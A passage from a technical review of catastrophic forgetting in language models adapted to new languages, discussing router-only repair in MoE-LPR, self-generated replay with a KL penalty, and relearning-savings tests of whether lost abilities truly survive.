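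These restorations show that changes in the restored layers caused much of the loss, and that the adapted layers around them can still work with the old ones. They don't show that the adapted model still had the lost ability, because the old layers bring part of the starting model back. The same limit applies to averaging the weights of an adapted model with those of its starting model, which *Luth* (2025) used to recover English scores lost in French fine-tuning. Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging*, repeatedly merged models trained on different parts of the data, which reduced forgetting in Bulgarian and German adaptation.

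### Retraining only the router

MoE-LPR is a rare case in which the old weights are certain to be intact. Zhou and colleagues froze all of Qwen1.5-1.8B and added five experts to each layer, along with a router that chooses among those experts and the original network. The main training on Greek, Hungarian and Turkish changed only these additions, so removing them would have restored the starting model exactly.

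The average score in English, Chinese and Spanish nevertheless fell from 53.97 to 47.14. The frozen weights had not changed, so the loss must have come from the router. It had been trained only on the added languages, and it sent tokens from the original languages to experts trained on Greek, Hungarian and Turkish.

Zhou and colleagues then froze the experts too and retrained only the router, on 50,000 documents in each original language and 100,000 in each added one. Besides the usual next-token loss, they penalised the router whenever it gave the original network a low score on a token from an original language:

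$$L_{\text{repair}}=L_{\text{next token}}-\gamma\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{original}}\log G_0(t)$$

$G_0(t)$ is the router's score for the original network on token $t$, and $\gamma$ was 0.1. The repair raised the average in the original languages to 52.12, recovering 73% of the loss, and left the average in the added languages almost unchanged (45.04 before, 45.07 after). Without the penalty, the average in the original languages reached 51.32, so most of the recovery came from ordinary next-token training of the router.

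Re-teaching is an unlikely explanation, because the router has only about 300,000 of the model's 5.8 billion weights, far too few to relearn what MMLU or HellaSwag tests. The French and Portuguese scores are a partial check, because the repair used no text in either language. The repaired model scored only slightly below the starting model in these languages, but the published comparison doesn't include scores from before the repair, so we can't tell how much the repair recovered.

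The remaining gap of 1.85 points in the original languages may come from the model's design, since the router always picks two experts and at least one of them is new. The MoE-LPR result doesn't show that losses from ordinary continual pretraining would be as easy to repair, because that training changes the old weights.

### Replaying text that the model wrote

Besides its simple arithmetic and sorting tasks, *Forgetting in Language Models* tests self-generated replay on natural language. The training adds a penalty on any change in the model's predictions for the replayed text:

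$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_{\text{start}}\,\|\,p_{\text{adapted}}\right)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the adapted model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the starting model. The researchers pretrained small transformers on English and then trained them on Spanish. A model that had seen only 20 tokens of pretraining text per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. But a 6-million-parameter model that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter learned Spanish and forgot much of its English when the penalty was weak, and kept its English but learned less Spanish when the penalty was strong. The researchers think that this model had little spare capacity, so new knowledge had to replace old.

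This would be real erasure, and it could affect the small models that developers often adapt, because companies train many of them for far longer than their size requires, up to about 60,000 tokens per parameter according to the paper.

Most of these experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters. In the only one with a billion-parameter model, researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a programming language for describing computer chips. To get replay text, they gave the model only the special marker that begins a document, and it generated text resembling its pretraining data. The penalty almost eliminated the loss on three English tests of knowledge and reasoning, and it worked equally well with real text from another model's pretraining data. Ordinary next-token training on that real text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the text was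 new to the model. Developers who replay substitute text risk the same result, although such replay did reduce forgetting in the German runs of Thede and colleagues.

Self-generated replay prevents losses but doesn't test whether an ability survived. The replay text comes from the starting model, so training a damaged model on it would re-teach what the starting model knew.

### Recovery or re-teaching

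If a model's Chinese returns after more training on Chinese, the training may simply have taught it Chinese again. An evaluator needs to know how quickly a model that never knew Chinese would learn from the same text. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured human memory in a similar way in 1885, by how much faster people relearned material than they had first learned it. If $n$ is the number of training steps needed to reach a fixed score, the saving is

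$$\text{saving}=1-\frac{n_{\text{relearning}}}{n_{\text{first learning}}}$$

A saving close to 1 means that almost everything survived, and a saving of zero means that the earlier learning no longer helps.

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with speech recognition models. They trained some models on German and then only on French. After 4,000 steps of French, these models predicted German words no better from the actual audio than from scrambled audio. When retrained on German after their French training was complete, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French. To check whether any earlier language would help as much, the researchers also trained some models on English and then French. The models that had first learned German needed 12.8% fewer steps than these, so most of the saving depended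 on German itself. Much of the saving disappeared when the researchers replaced the lowest layers, which process sounds, with those of a French-only model.

So only a small trace of German had survived, since relearning still took about 86% of the steps that a model new to German needed. Without the French-only models for comparison, researchers could have mistaken this fast relearning for an almost intact ability. Text models have no layers for sound, so the location of the trace may not carry over to them.

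*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhe Zhou, 2026) tests single facts with stricter controls. Zhou taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". For comparison, some copies of the model saw the name and the answer only in separate sentences, and others learned a wrong element for Myrorak. Zhou then trained all the copies on about 3,000 unrelated facts before teaching them the correct fact.

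For each copy, he measured the gain in the log-odds of the right answer over the first 16 training steps and averaged it over several points. The copies that had once known the fact gained 0.177 more than those that had only seen its parts, and the difference was positive in all three training runs. Copies that had learned a wrong answer had no advantage over those that had only seen the parts, so practice with the question alone doesn't explain the effect. Having once known the fact saved about 0.7 of a step, or 18% of the roughly four steps that a completely new fact needed.

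When relearning began, the copies that had known the fact still gave the right answer a higher probability, so the fact had not fully disappeared. The advantage remained when Zhou adjusted for this head start. He also tried to erase the difference by training on wrong answers at a high learning rate, but this damaged the model so badly that the comparison became meaningless.

Further training can also change a score for reasons unrelated to what it teaches. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested this when they repaired their Greek models with reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check. The share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24% to 2.5%. A control model that received random rewards did not improve in this way, so the improvement came from the rewards. The same training only partly restored the model's ability to follow an instruction to reason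 in English. The rate at which it did so rose by 9.1 points, whereas the starting model had followed the instruction every time.

A full relearning test for continual pretraining would need two models that differ only in whether they learned Chinese before their Greek training. Suppose the model that had learned Chinese needs 50 million tokens of Chinese to regain its old C-Eval score, and the other needs 5 billion to reach it. That 99% saving would be strong evidence that the first model had kept its Chinese. If the first model needed 4 billion tokens, the saving would be only 20%. Building the second model would mean repeating the pretraining without Chinese, which is too expensive at the size of most models that developers adapt. The split test of Zheng and colleagues is cheaper, but it is valid only if the retraining text contains none of the facts in the test.
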